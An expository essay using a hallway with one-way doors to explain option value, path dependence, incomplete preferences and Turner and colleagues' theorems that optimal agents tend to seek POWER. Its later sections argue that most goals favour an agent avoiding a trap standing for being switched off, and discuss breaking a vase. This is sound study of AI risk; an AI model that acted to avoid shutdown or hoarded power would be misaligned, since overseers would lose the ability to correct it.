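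In the experiments, letting plans branch helped mainly when the agent could observe something in time to act on it. On four tasks in which an agent could fall through ice, cross a cracked floor or break its arm without warning, branching raised the success rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points. On the locked-door task, with a perfect simulator in place of the learned one, it raised the success rate from 59 to 87 per cent.

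All these calculations assume that the agent will act sensibly on what it learns. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which cites Arrow and Fisher on the value of waiting for information, gives an example of an agent that doesn't. The agent has to make three decisions that depend on two facts, and its memory holds only one of them. Used well, that memory lowers the expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. But an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever a fact is missing still has an expected loss of 3/8, so the memory is worth nothing to it. Likewise, an agent that walks east to read the sign but then guesses without reading it gets 0.45, which is less than it gave up.

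Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on the first decision. They have in mind research on wild plants, which continues whether or not anyone develops the tract. But if entering a room is the only way to find out what it holds, the agent learns nothing by waiting outside.

### When waiting does not pay

So far we have assumed that reading the sign takes no time. If it takes k extra steps, going east is worth 0.9ᵏ⁺¹, which is more than 0.6 for up to three extra steps. An agent already in the antechamber should be willing to spend up to six, because its alternative is now a guess worth 0.5. So if reading takes four to six steps, an agent that went east because it thought the sign was quicker to read should still stay and read it, even though going east was a mistake.

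Traeger gives an example in which the choice between starting a project now and waiting depends on the discount factor. The project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so starting now is worth 1 on average. If the planner waits one period, they learn the outcome and go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 1.5 times the discount factor. Waiting is therefore better if the discount factor is above two thirds. At 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, so the planner should start at once. Learning the outcome would still add 0.3 to the value of waiting, but this is less than the loss from the delay.

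The agent can also lose an option while it waits. Suppose that each extra step spent reading carries a 10 per cent chance that both doors jam for good and leave the agent with nothing. Each extra step now multiplies the value of going east by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going east is worth 0.73 after one extra step and 0.59, less than A, after two. The risk therefore reduces the longest acceptable wait from three extra steps to one.

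Economists call it the "irreversibility effect" when the prospect of learning makes a smaller initial commitment optimal. The simple proof covers all-or-nothing decisions, such as walking through a door. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann warns that some conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails for people with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning people who are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. Irreversibility and uncertainty alone are therefore not enough to establish "keep your options open" as a rule.

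A stranger problem arises when waiting is always slightly better. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves every day. If the person always waits because the wine will be better tomorrow, they never drink it, which is the worst possible result.

The antechamber can work the same way. Suppose the agent can wait there without discounting, and B gives a single reward of n/(n + 1) if the agent enters after n steps. Entering after one step gives 1/2, after two 2/3, and after three 3/4. Waiting one more step before entering always increases the reward, so no policy is optimal. An agent that always waits never enters B and gets 0.

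In this example, discounting solves the problem. At γ = 0.9, entering after three steps is worth about 0.547, more than after two (0.540) or four (0.525). A known deadline would also solve it, as would accepting slightly less than the best reward. An agent content to come within 0.01 of the limit can enter after 99 steps. But discounting does not help if the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. At γ = 0.9, if the reward grows by 12 per cent per step, waiting one more step is always better than entering now. This requires a reward that grows without limit, so it can't happen on a map where rewards have a ceiling.

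Pollock's wine example involves no uncertainty, and the drinker learns nothing new by waiting. The option to drink the wine later has value only if the drinker eventually uses it, and a drinker who looks only one day ahead never does.

### Doors without signs

So far, the agent has known the odds and could usually find a sign. In the next case there is no sign, and the agent in the antechamber is a learning program with no information about which room gives 1 and which gives 0. Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents, used a pair of environments of this kind, known as heaven and hell. In one, the first of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the second leads to the lowest. In the other, the outcomes are swapped.

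No learner can do well in both versions. It has seen the same things in both when it chooses, so it must enter B with the same probability, q, in each. If B is the good room, it falls short of an informed agent by 1 − q on average; if C is the good room, it falls short by q. These shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. A more intelligent learner faces the same limit, because it sees a difference between the versions only after its choice is irreversible.

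The same ignorance does little harm when the doors are two-way. A learner that enters the wrong room can leave and reach the right one two steps later than it could have, so at γ = 0.9 its discounted reward is 0.81 instead of 1. The loss is at most 0.19, and it shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. When the doors are one-way, a wrong guess loses the full 1 whatever the value of γ. Proofs that a learner will eventually do as well as an informed agent therefore usually assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

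*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* has a theorem that looks similar but has a different cause. The theorem is about planners that predict only the average of the possible next states. In one of its two environments, crossing a patch of ice always takes ten blocks of time. In the other, the agent falls through half the time and stays there until the episode ends after 50 blocks. A detour takes 20 blocks in both. The average prediction is the same in both by construction, so the planner has to treat them alike. If it crosses, it loses ten blocks on average in the second environment, and if it takes the detour, it loses ten in the first. A better model solves this problem, because a planner that accurately predicts the separate outcomes chooses correctly in both environments. With the unmarked doors, the agent has no information from which to build a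 better model.

A learner can still have beliefs about the doors. One that is 90 per cent sure of B will enter B and expect 0.9. That is the best choice given its belief, but it gets nothing if the belief is wrong. A false belief can also keep an agent from discovering that it is false. Suppose the sign is back and the agent is at the start again, but it thinks there is a chance x that B and C are both empty. Going east is then worth 0.9 × (1 − x) to it, so it goes west to A if x is above one third. If the rooms were never both empty, nothing that happens in A will correct its belief.

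Outside information, such as a report from another agent, can help. A hundred agents in identical antechambers, with the good room the same for all of them, get an average total of 50 if they all guess. If one agent goes first, still with only an even chance of finding the good room, and the other ninety-nine can wait one step for its report, the average total is 0.5 + 99 × 0.9 = 89.6.

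## Path dependence: what earlier moves fix

An agent in the hallway gains nothing by remembering its route, because its best action depends only on the cell it is in. But the room it ends up in depends on the doors it took before, which is usually called path dependence. People use that term for at least three things. Past moves can limit what an agent can still reach. Small accidents can lead a process to one of several self-sustaining outcomes. And when an agent's preferences leave a choice open, whatever it meets first can determine its choice.

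### What the agent can still reach

Going through a one-way door always reduces what an agent can still reach, even when the agent chooses well. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.6 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.3 in C, going east is the right choice, even though the agent can then never reach A.

The economic historian Paul David put this kind of path dependence into mathematical terms. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) begins with ergodic processes, whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on where they started. Suppose every door in the hallway opens both ways, and a walker chooses at random among its available moves, which include staying put when it is in a room with a good. In the long run, it spends 2/11 of its time in each of A, B and C, wherever it began.

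With one-way doors, a random walker from the start ends up in A half the time and in B and C a quarter of the time each. One that begins in the antechamber never ends up in A. David calls such outcomes path dependent, and they arise whenever a process has two or more separate places that it can reach but not leave. The walker's odds at each door still depend only on the cell it is in. An agent's earlier moves can therefore affect where it ends up, even though they have no bearing on what it should do next once its current cell is known.

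The random walker's final position depends on its route only if more than one door is one-way. If only A's door were one-way, the walker would eventually end up in A, whatever it did first.

### Lock-in by small accidents

The hallway's one-way doors are built into the map, but the interesting cases in economics are those in which choices become hard to reverse without anyone designing them that way. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the better it is to join them, so eventually everyone drives on the same side. A small event in the first week, such as a dog running into the road, may determine which side that is.

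Arthur's model has two technologies, here called X and Y, and a long line of people who each permanently adopt one of them. Half prefer X and half prefer Y, and they arrive in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version, in which a person's favourite is at first worth 10 to them and the other technology 8. Every ten people who adopt a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone who comes later.

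While the numbers of adopters are close, each person chooses their favourite, so X's lead over Y is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each new adopter. Once either technology leads by more than 20, its popularity outweighs everyone's tastes, and all later adopters choose it. On average this takes 21², or 441, adopters. Someone who knows all the values but not the order of arrival can predict that one technology will take over, but has only a 50% chance of predicting which. Arthur (1989) calls this takeover "lock-in" in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

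The lead is the state of this process, so here too the next step depends only on the present state. One could draw the model as a corridor of 43 cells with a one-way door at each end, but that map would only show what happens once the doors exist. Arthur explains how the doors form, though how often they form in real markets is a question for historians.

The locked-in technology may also be the worse one. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. X is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while Y is worth 4 at first and gains 3. The first person takes X, and so does everyone after, because Y never gets its first adopter. Any group of more than 61 people would have been better off in total if everyone had taken Y. This happens because each person considers only what the technologies are worth to them on the day they choose, and it doesn't depend on chance.

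### The keyboard and the coal wagon

The best-known real case of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. Before 1873, the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would clash less often, and the arms maker Remington then sold it with the QWERTY layout. David (1985) estimates in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided the clashes by other means, so the layout had lost its original purpose, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

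David's explanation is touch typing, which was tied to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David thought this accident was very costly, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

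In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Puffert's survey of the dispute partly supports each side. The experiments that David cited were dubious, and retraining would probably cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered typing lessons, but didn't show that any did. Earlier events may well have determined which keyboard won, though with a much smaller loss than David supposed.

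Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, argue more generally that lock-in to a worse product is rare. If people can see that Y will be better in the end, someone can make money by getting them to adopt it. A firm that owned Y could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns either technology. Laboratory evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

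Britain's small coal wagons support David's side better than the keyboard does. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, replacing them with modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. They stayed in use until the state took over the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War. Many of the wagons belonged to the mines, the law protected their owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

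Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. On David's reading, Liebowitz and Margolis worry only about outcomes that people could still profit from escaping, after paying all the costs. By that standard, no outcome behind a strictly one-way door counts as an error, because escape is impossible. David replies that the cost of escaping may itself result from the earlier choice.

In the hallway, an agent that has entered A by mistake should stay there if the penalty for leaving is high enough, and in that case nothing is wrong by the stricter standard. But at γ = 0.9 the agent lost 1.2 by taking the wrong first step, and David wants economists to count this loss.

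### A learner that shuts its own door

A single learner can lock itself in, even on a map where it can undo everything. Suppose the learner returns to the start after every visit to a good, and all the doors open again. C and discounting play no part here. A visit to A always pays 0.6. A visit to B pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so B pays 0.2 more per visit on average. The learner doesn't know these payoffs in advance. It tries each good once, then always goes to the one with the higher average payoff so far, choosing B in a tie.

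With probability 0.2, the first visit to B gives no reward. B's average is then 0, below A's 0.6, and the learner never goes back to B. If the first visit gives a reward, the learner returns, and with probability 0.2 the second visit gives none. B's average then falls to 0.5, which is also below A's. The learner therefore abandons the better room within two visits in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent of runs. Later departures, for instance after two successes followed by two failures, bring the total to about 43 per cent.

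B's door is open at the start of every episode, so the irreversibility comes from the learner's estimate of B rather than from the map. Only another visit to B could change that estimate. A learner that underestimates B stops visiting and gets no more evidence, so the error persists, whereas an overestimate leads to more visits that correct it.

A different learning rule easily fixes this. If the learner begins by crediting B with five imaginary successes, the chance that it ever abandons B falls to about 1 per cent. Visiting the worse-looking room in one episode out of twenty would also correct the mistake eventually, with a small loss of reward. But no learning rule can help an agent that has already gone through a one-way door to A.

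Arthur noticed something similar in markets, where adopters take the best technology on offer and have no incentive to explore a promising but undeveloped one. But in Arthur's model a neglected technology actually stays worse, whereas in the hallway B is as good as ever and only the learner's estimate of it is wrong.

### Preferences with gaps

So far, every agent could rank the goods once it knew their rewards. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) considers an agent that can't. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. An agent with this attitude to A and B would stay in whichever room it reached first, even if someone opened all the doors.

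Thornley (2023) distinguishes this attitude from indifference in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and preferences that contain one are incomplete.

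Wentworth represents such an agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. If one member ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, one of them will veto any swap between A and B, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Such a committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as no chain of preferred swaps leads back to where it began.

Wentworth also shows how to turn dependence on the past into dependence on the state. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as two states, the traveller's preferences no longer depend on anything outside the state. Like the traveller's previous city, the learner's record of B is a hidden part of the state.

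A one-way-door map cannot show that an agent has a gap, because an agent that stays in A may be unable to leave. Making the doors two-way does not solve the problem. Take an agent with a complete ranking that gets 0.6 per step in A and the same in B. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 6, and moving to the other room takes two steps without reward, so the agent won't move until the other room gives more than about 0.74 per step. It ignores small improvements in either direction, just as an agent with a gap would, but only because moving delays the reward. A fair test would have to swap the goods where the agent stands, with no delay or lost reward.

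### Does a gap cost the agent anything?

The traditional objection to unusual preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent willingly makes but that leaves it worse off. Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend all the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness of preferences. People in AI safety have often claimed there are theorems proving that an agent is liable to choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another available one if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes completeness.

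The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences that fits the hallway exactly if C is now a slightly worse version of A. The agent prefers A to C but can't rank B against either of them. At the start it doesn't prefer A to B, so it may go east to the antechamber. There it doesn't prefer B to C, so it may enter C. It then has C when it could have had A. If it picks a door at random whenever it has no preference, it ends up with C a quarter of the time.

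Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down A enters B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred C to B. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson's book has a chapter against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one would now prefer something else. That objection seems weaker here, because Thornley's policy only decides between options that the agent's preferences leave open.

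Under this policy, an agent's permitted moves depend on its history as well as its current cell. In the antechamber, an agent that came from the start has turned down A and must enter B, while an agent that began there has turned down nothing and may enter either room. An agent with complete preferences gains nothing by remembering its route, but an agent following this policy needs to remember it unless the designer makes "has turned down A" part of the state.

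Wentworth gave up the original position for another reason, after an argument with Nate Soares. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recreates their disagreement. One speaker argues that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but doesn't give systems the same reason to avoid path dependence. The other thinks a capable system would also take free gains.

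*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and a co-author, develops this second point. Suppose the committee has A and will be offered a trade of A for B, and later a trade of B for A-plus, a better version of A. Both members prefer A-plus to A. But the member who prefers A to B vetoes the first trade, and if the committee did hold B, the other member would veto the second, so the committee keeps A. Before any offers arrive, the members could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, the committee becomes more likely to end up with A-plus and less likely to end up with A, while the chance of B stays the same, so both members gain. If they keep signing such contracts until no gains remain, the committee behaves like an agent with a complete ranking.

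Wentworth and the co-author call this a sketch and list several problems with it. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The second problem seems more serious, because an agent that expects a later offer of A-plus can accept B in order to get it, without signing a contract or ranking A against B. The argument works best for an agent that doesn't look ahead but whose preferences come from a process that does, such as a designer's choices. A designer may also want to keep the gaps in the agent's preferences, and researchers have deliberately trained agents to lack certain preferences.

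The contract is worth signing only if the second exchange can happen. In the hallway, an agent that has entered B can't exchange B for anything, so its committee has no further exchanges to veto.

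## Theorems about which door most goals favour

In the earlier calculations, someone always knew the agent's goal, or at least the odds on each reward. Now suppose that only the agent knows its goal. An observer outside the hallway has only the floor plan and wants to predict which door the agent will take first.

In 2019, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote that artificial intelligence never needed to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responds by counting the goals for which each move is optimal. If a move is optimal for most of the goals an agent might have, an observer can expect an optimal agent to make it, even if the agent has no instincts.

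### Drawing a goal at random

To count goals, the observer first needs to draw them at random. The simplest way is to give every cell its own reward, independent of the others and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. This includes the antechamber, which had no reward before. Let a, b and c be the rewards in the three rooms and w the reward in the antechamber. The start's reward makes no difference, since the agent leaves at once by either door.

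Going west is worth the equivalent of a constant reward of a per step, and going east is worth (1 − γ)w + γ max(b, c) per step. When γ is close to 1, the step in the antechamber hardly counts, so the agent compares a with the larger of b and c. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the largest reward, and two of them are to the east, so east is optimal for two thirds of goals. When γ is close to 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares a with w. Each is equally likely to be the larger, so each door is optimal for half of all goals.

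Because a is uniform, the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. For any γ between 0 and 1, the share of goals for which east is optimal is therefore the average worth of going east. The average of w is 1/2 and the average of the larger of b and c is 2/3, so the share is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9 this is 65 per cent. Turner and colleagues give the same formula for a map of this shape.

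The share depends on the antechamber's random reward. If the antechamber always gives 0, as in the earlier sections, the share is only 2γ/3. That is close to two thirds for a very patient agent and 60 per cent at γ = 0.9, but less than half when γ is below 0.75. An observer who thinks agents seldom care about corridors should therefore expect an impatient agent to go west.

### POWER and optimality probability

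The share just calculated is what Turner calls optimality probability. Let D be the distribution from which the observer draws reward functions R. The optimality probability of an action at state s is

P(the action is optimal at s, given γ), for R drawn from D.

Turner and colleagues first define this probability for whole courses through the map. A door's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the courses that begin with it. In the hallway, the courses to B and C each have a probability of (3 + γ)/12, which add up to the 1/2 + γ/6 for east.

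POWER, which Turner writes in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures a state instead of an action. It is the average, over possible goals, of how well an optimal agent can do from that state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of s to an agent that behaves optimally for R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. This value includes R(s), the reward of the agent's current cell, whereas the earlier sums began with the next cell. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change it. The factor in front converts the remainder into a constant reward per step.

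An agent in A has no choice left, so its POWER is the average of a, which is 1/2. From the antechamber, the agent takes the better of B and C, so its POWER there is 2/3. From the start, it gets the larger of a and (1 − γ)w + γ max(b, c), which averages 2/3 + γ²/12. As γ approaches 1, this approaches 3/4, the average of the largest of three uniform draws.

| Cell | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ near 1 |
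|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Antechamber | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With uniform rewards, every state has a POWER of at least 1/2. On a five-cell map, a state's POWER can be at most 5/6, and only if the agent can reach any cell in one step and stay there.

One move "seeks more POWER" than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Going east therefore seeks more POWER than going west. But for a very patient agent, going east also reduces POWER, from 3/4 to 2/3, and entering B reduces it again to 1/2. In the limit as γ approaches 1, no move can be expected to increase POWER, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach afterwards. A move can therefore "seek more POWER" merely by losing less of it than the alternative. Turner and colleagues compare such an agent to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

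They also prove that if an agent can get from each of two cells to the other in a single step, the POWER of the two cells differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent, with γ near 1, can therefore lose much POWER in one step only if it can't step straight back, as when it goes through a one-way door.

Which of two states has more POWER can depend on γ. Turner and colleagues compare a state next to two final rooms with one that leads through an empty corridor to three final rooms. The first has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The second has 1/2 + γ/4, so it has more only if γ is above 2/3. This dependence on γ is one advantage of POWER over an older measure called empowerment, which on a map without chance is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could occupy after n steps. From the hallway's start, empowerment is 1 bit for one step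 and about 1.6 bits for two, so someone has to choose how many steps to count.

The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent plays perfectly, which can give odd results. There is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an enormous number of actions, only two of which lead to two particular rooms. An agent that explores at random will probably never find either action, yet both rooms add to the state's POWER. For such cases they define a second version, which averages over the policies that the agent can come up with.

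### Swapping the rewards

The two-thirds result does not depend on rewards being uniformly distributed. The earlier goal had rewards of 0.6 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.3 in C, and there are six ways to assign those numbers to the three rooms. The 0.8 is in A in two of them and east of the start in the other four, where going east is optimal for γ close to 1. The same holds for any three different numbers.

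The general proofs use a single swap. For any goal for which a very patient agent should go west, swapping the rewards of A and B puts the largest reward in B, so the agent should then go east. Different goals remain different after the swap, so there are at least as many east goals as west goals. The swap doesn't turn every east goal into a west goal, because a goal whose best room is C is still an east goal afterwards. These extra goals give east a majority rather than a tie.

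The first version of the theorems assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform draw above. By July 2021, Turner and colleagues had dropped this assumption and could prove the result separately for each goal's orbit, which is Turner's term for the set of all goals made by permuting that goal's rewards among the states. "Most goals favour east" then means that east is at least as good as west for at least half of the goals in every orbit.

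This theorem is stronger, but it gives an observer no reason to give up a well-founded belief about which room is best. Suppose the observer has good reason to give A a 90 per cent probability of being the best room, and B and C 5 per cent each. The observer should then expect a patient agent to go west. Swapping A with B, or A with C, produces a belief that gives east a probability of 95 per cent. Two of the three versions therefore favour east, but the observer's own belief favours west. Whether a count over permuted goals is any guide to the goals of real agents is a separate dispute.

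Turner used the swap to argue that the simplicity of a goal offers little protection. A program that computes a west goal needs only a few more instructions to exchange two rewards and compute an east goal. If the exchange takes 20 extra bits and the observer halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, each swapped goal has at least about a millionth of the original's probability. Turner conceded that such a bound is weak but thought the true figure was far higher.

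The swap can also work for agents that are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing the agent's goal redirects it to a different outcome. For example, an agent might enter its best room 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent. It then goes east with probability 0.8 if its best room is B or C, and 0.4 if its best room is A, so for two thirds of goals it is more likely to go east than west. The argument does not apply to an agent that turns west regardless of its goal, because that agent is not retargetable. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also reports lower bounds. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of an agent's possible settings that lead it to seek power.

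Turner has since become more doubtful about how useful the early theorems are. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an essay that explains them, calling the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the essay gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Thorstad, who calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model, denies that it shows agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

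### When one side contains a copy of the other

Exchanging the rewards of A and B is not enough if the agent heavily discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.5, A gives 0.8, B gives 0.6, and C and the antechamber give nothing. West is optimal. After the exchange, A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.8, but B is one step further away, so going east is worth only 0.4 and west is still optimal. To get a result for every γ, the swap has to match the two routes step by step.

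If we add an empty vestibule between the start and A, the east side contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the west side, plus a path that ends in C. An agent that goes west now spends one step in the vestibule and the rest in A. If we swap the vestibule with the antechamber, and A with B, this becomes one step in the antechamber and the rest in B, which the agent can do by going east.

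Turner and colleagues prove that in such a case, if rewards are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution, the side with more courses has both the higher optimality probability and the higher POWER at every γ between 0 and 1. The proof requires that the agent can reach each side only through that side's door, that the permutation leaves all other cells unchanged, and that the extra course is strictly best for some goal. With the vestibule in place and uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour east rises from a half when γ is near 0 to two thirds when γ is near 1.

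The original hallway has no such copy, because an agent that goes west stays in one cell forever, while one that goes east must first pass through the antechamber, and no relabelling turns one course into the other. East still has a majority at every γ if rewards are uniform, but that follows from the formula 1/2 + γ/6, not from the theorem.

### Patient agents at a fork

If the agent cares only about its average reward over the long run, the steps along the way stop mattering. The observer can ignore the corridors and look at how an agent might divide its time in the end. In the hallway, the three possibilities worth considering are spending all its time in A, in B or in C.

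The theorem for this case applies to a fork whose two sides share none of these long-run possibilities. If a permutation matches every possibility on one side with one on the other, then the larger side is optimal at least as often and has at least as much POWER. If the larger side has unmatched possibilities, it is optimal strictly more often and has strictly more POWER. The hallway meets these conditions without a vestibule. When rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, each final room is equally likely to be the best. If the antechamber had ten rooms behind it instead of two, east would therefore be optimal for 10/11 of goals. Because the share of goals favouring each side changes continuously with γ, a strict majority in the limit also holds for every γ above some threshold below 1, which depends on the map.

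Turner applied this to tic-tac-toe against an opponent with a fixed strategy. When the game ends, the final board repeats forever, and each board has a random reward, so winning is not rewarded in itself. In one position, all but one of the agent's moves end the game at once, and the remaining move can lead to five final boards. If the agent is patient, that move is optimal for 50 per cent of goals and each of the others for 10 per cent, which implies that five moves end the game and ten final boards are possible. Prolonging the game is therefore five times as likely to be optimal as any one move that ends it, but only as likely as all five combined.

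A move can be optimal for more goals than any other move and still be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the favoured move is optimal for only two fifths of goals.

Another example is the three-by-four grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has eleven open cells. The agent can stand still in any cell, but one of them is a trap that it can't leave. A very patient agent goes to whichever cell has the highest reward. This is the trap for only one goal in eleven, so the other ten elevenths of goals favour avoiding it. If the trap represents being switched off, and the agent will end up there unless it acts to prevent it, then the same ten elevenths favour prevention, however complicated that is. Adding more cells increases this share, so the result depends on how finely the map is divided.

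The trap is a special case because the agent cannot leave it. A patient robot is unlikely to stay for good in the middle of a particular room, since some other spot is probably better, but it may cross the middle on its way there. The theorem about long-run behaviour covers where agents settle, and it does not imply that they avoid places they can pass through.

### Where POWER and the majority part ways

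The theorems give conditions under which the move with more POWER is also the one that most goals favour. If the conditions fail, most goals may favour the move with less POWER. Suppose A's room gets a second one-way door, which leads into the antechamber. An agent in A can now stay there or go on to B or C. For γ near 1, A's POWER rises to 3/4, above the antechamber's 2/3, so going west now gives the agent more POWER. But an agent whose best room is B or C still goes east, because going through A would only delay its arrival, so only a third of goals favour west. This example adapts a counterexample from an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to the hallway. The fork theorem does not apply because the two sides overlap.

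A critic put the same problem to Turner with a map of five cells in a row. In each cell the agent can either stay or move to the next one, and the last cell stands for being switched off. For a patient agent, the first cell has the most POWER, 5/6, because all five cells are still within reach. But it is the best cell for only a fifth of goals, so leaving it is better for the other four fifths. Leaving is also better for three quarters of goals in the second cell and two thirds in the third, even though staying would preserve the most POWER in each case.

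Turner replied that the theorems implied this. An agent that stays can still reach every cell it could reach by moving on, so the two sets of cells overlap and the fork theorem does not apply. Turner added that four fifths of goals still favour stopping somewhere before the last cell, so most optimal agents avoid being switched off. Both points are correct. The critic also complained more broadly that the paper had no simple description of the maps it covers, and Turner agreed that it needed one.

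On another map, which path most goals favour depends on the distribution from which rewards are drawn. The agent stands at a crossroads, and all paths are one-way. One path leads to a glade, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to an oasis, then to a rock, and then to either the mountains or a house, where the agent stays. The oasis has more POWER than the glade at every γ above 0 because an agent at the oasis still has a choice to make. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, most goals also favour the oasis.

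Rewards can also be drawn from a skewed distribution in which the chance of a reward below x is x², so that high rewards are common. For this distribution, Turner and colleagues report that the glade is optimal for about 91 per cent of goals at γ = 0.12. That figure cannot be right, because with so low a γ the agent is mostly comparing the glade with the oasis. Their rewards have the same distribution, so the share must be close to half.

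The exact share follows from the paper's definitions. Let y be the value per step of taking the path to the oasis, which is (1 − γ) times the oasis's reward, plus γ(1 − γ) times the rock's, plus γ² times the better of the last two. The glade's reward falls below y with probability y², so the glade is optimal for a share of goals equal to 1 minus the average of y². This share is about 51 per cent at γ = 0.12 and never much higher at any other γ.

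The counterexample therefore still holds, but with a very small majority. It holds because y is an average of several rewards and so is seldom very high, while a single draw from this distribution is more often above its mean than below it. Once γ is above about 0.43, most goals favour the oasis again. In the hallway, east keeps its majority under the same skewed distribution at every γ above 0. But the crossroads proves that the map alone does not always show which move most goals favour.

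### The vase and the ghosts

Two further disputes were about whether particular maps meet the conditions. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues had suggested that a robot crossing a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options. The critic objected that many goals have nothing to do with vases, and that an optimal robot with such a goal has no reason to be careful. The critic also used the swapping argument against Turner. If we swap the rewards of each "intact" state and its matching "broken" state, every goal that favours keeping the vase becomes one that favours breaking it.

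Turner answered that a robot can do strictly more with an intact vase, including breaking it later. Turner added that the claim was only that most optimal robots would not break the vase immediately, but the critic was not persuaded.

The disagreement depends on how many lasting states keep the vase intact, as a very small model shows. Suppose the world has just two lasting states, vase intact and vase broken, and the robot can go from the first to the second but not back. With independent uniform rewards, half of goals favour the broken state. The option to break the vase later doesn't change that share, because a robot that prefers the broken state does best to break the vase at once. But if the robot can leave the intact vase on either of two shelves, there are two lasting intact states and one broken one, and two thirds of goals favour keeping the vase intact, for γ near 1. This is consistent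 with Turner's later comment that the argument might narrowly fail for the room as drawn, but should work if the robot could move the vase without destroying it. The model has no bearing on the objection about indifferent goals, because indifference has a probability of zero when every state gets its own random reward.

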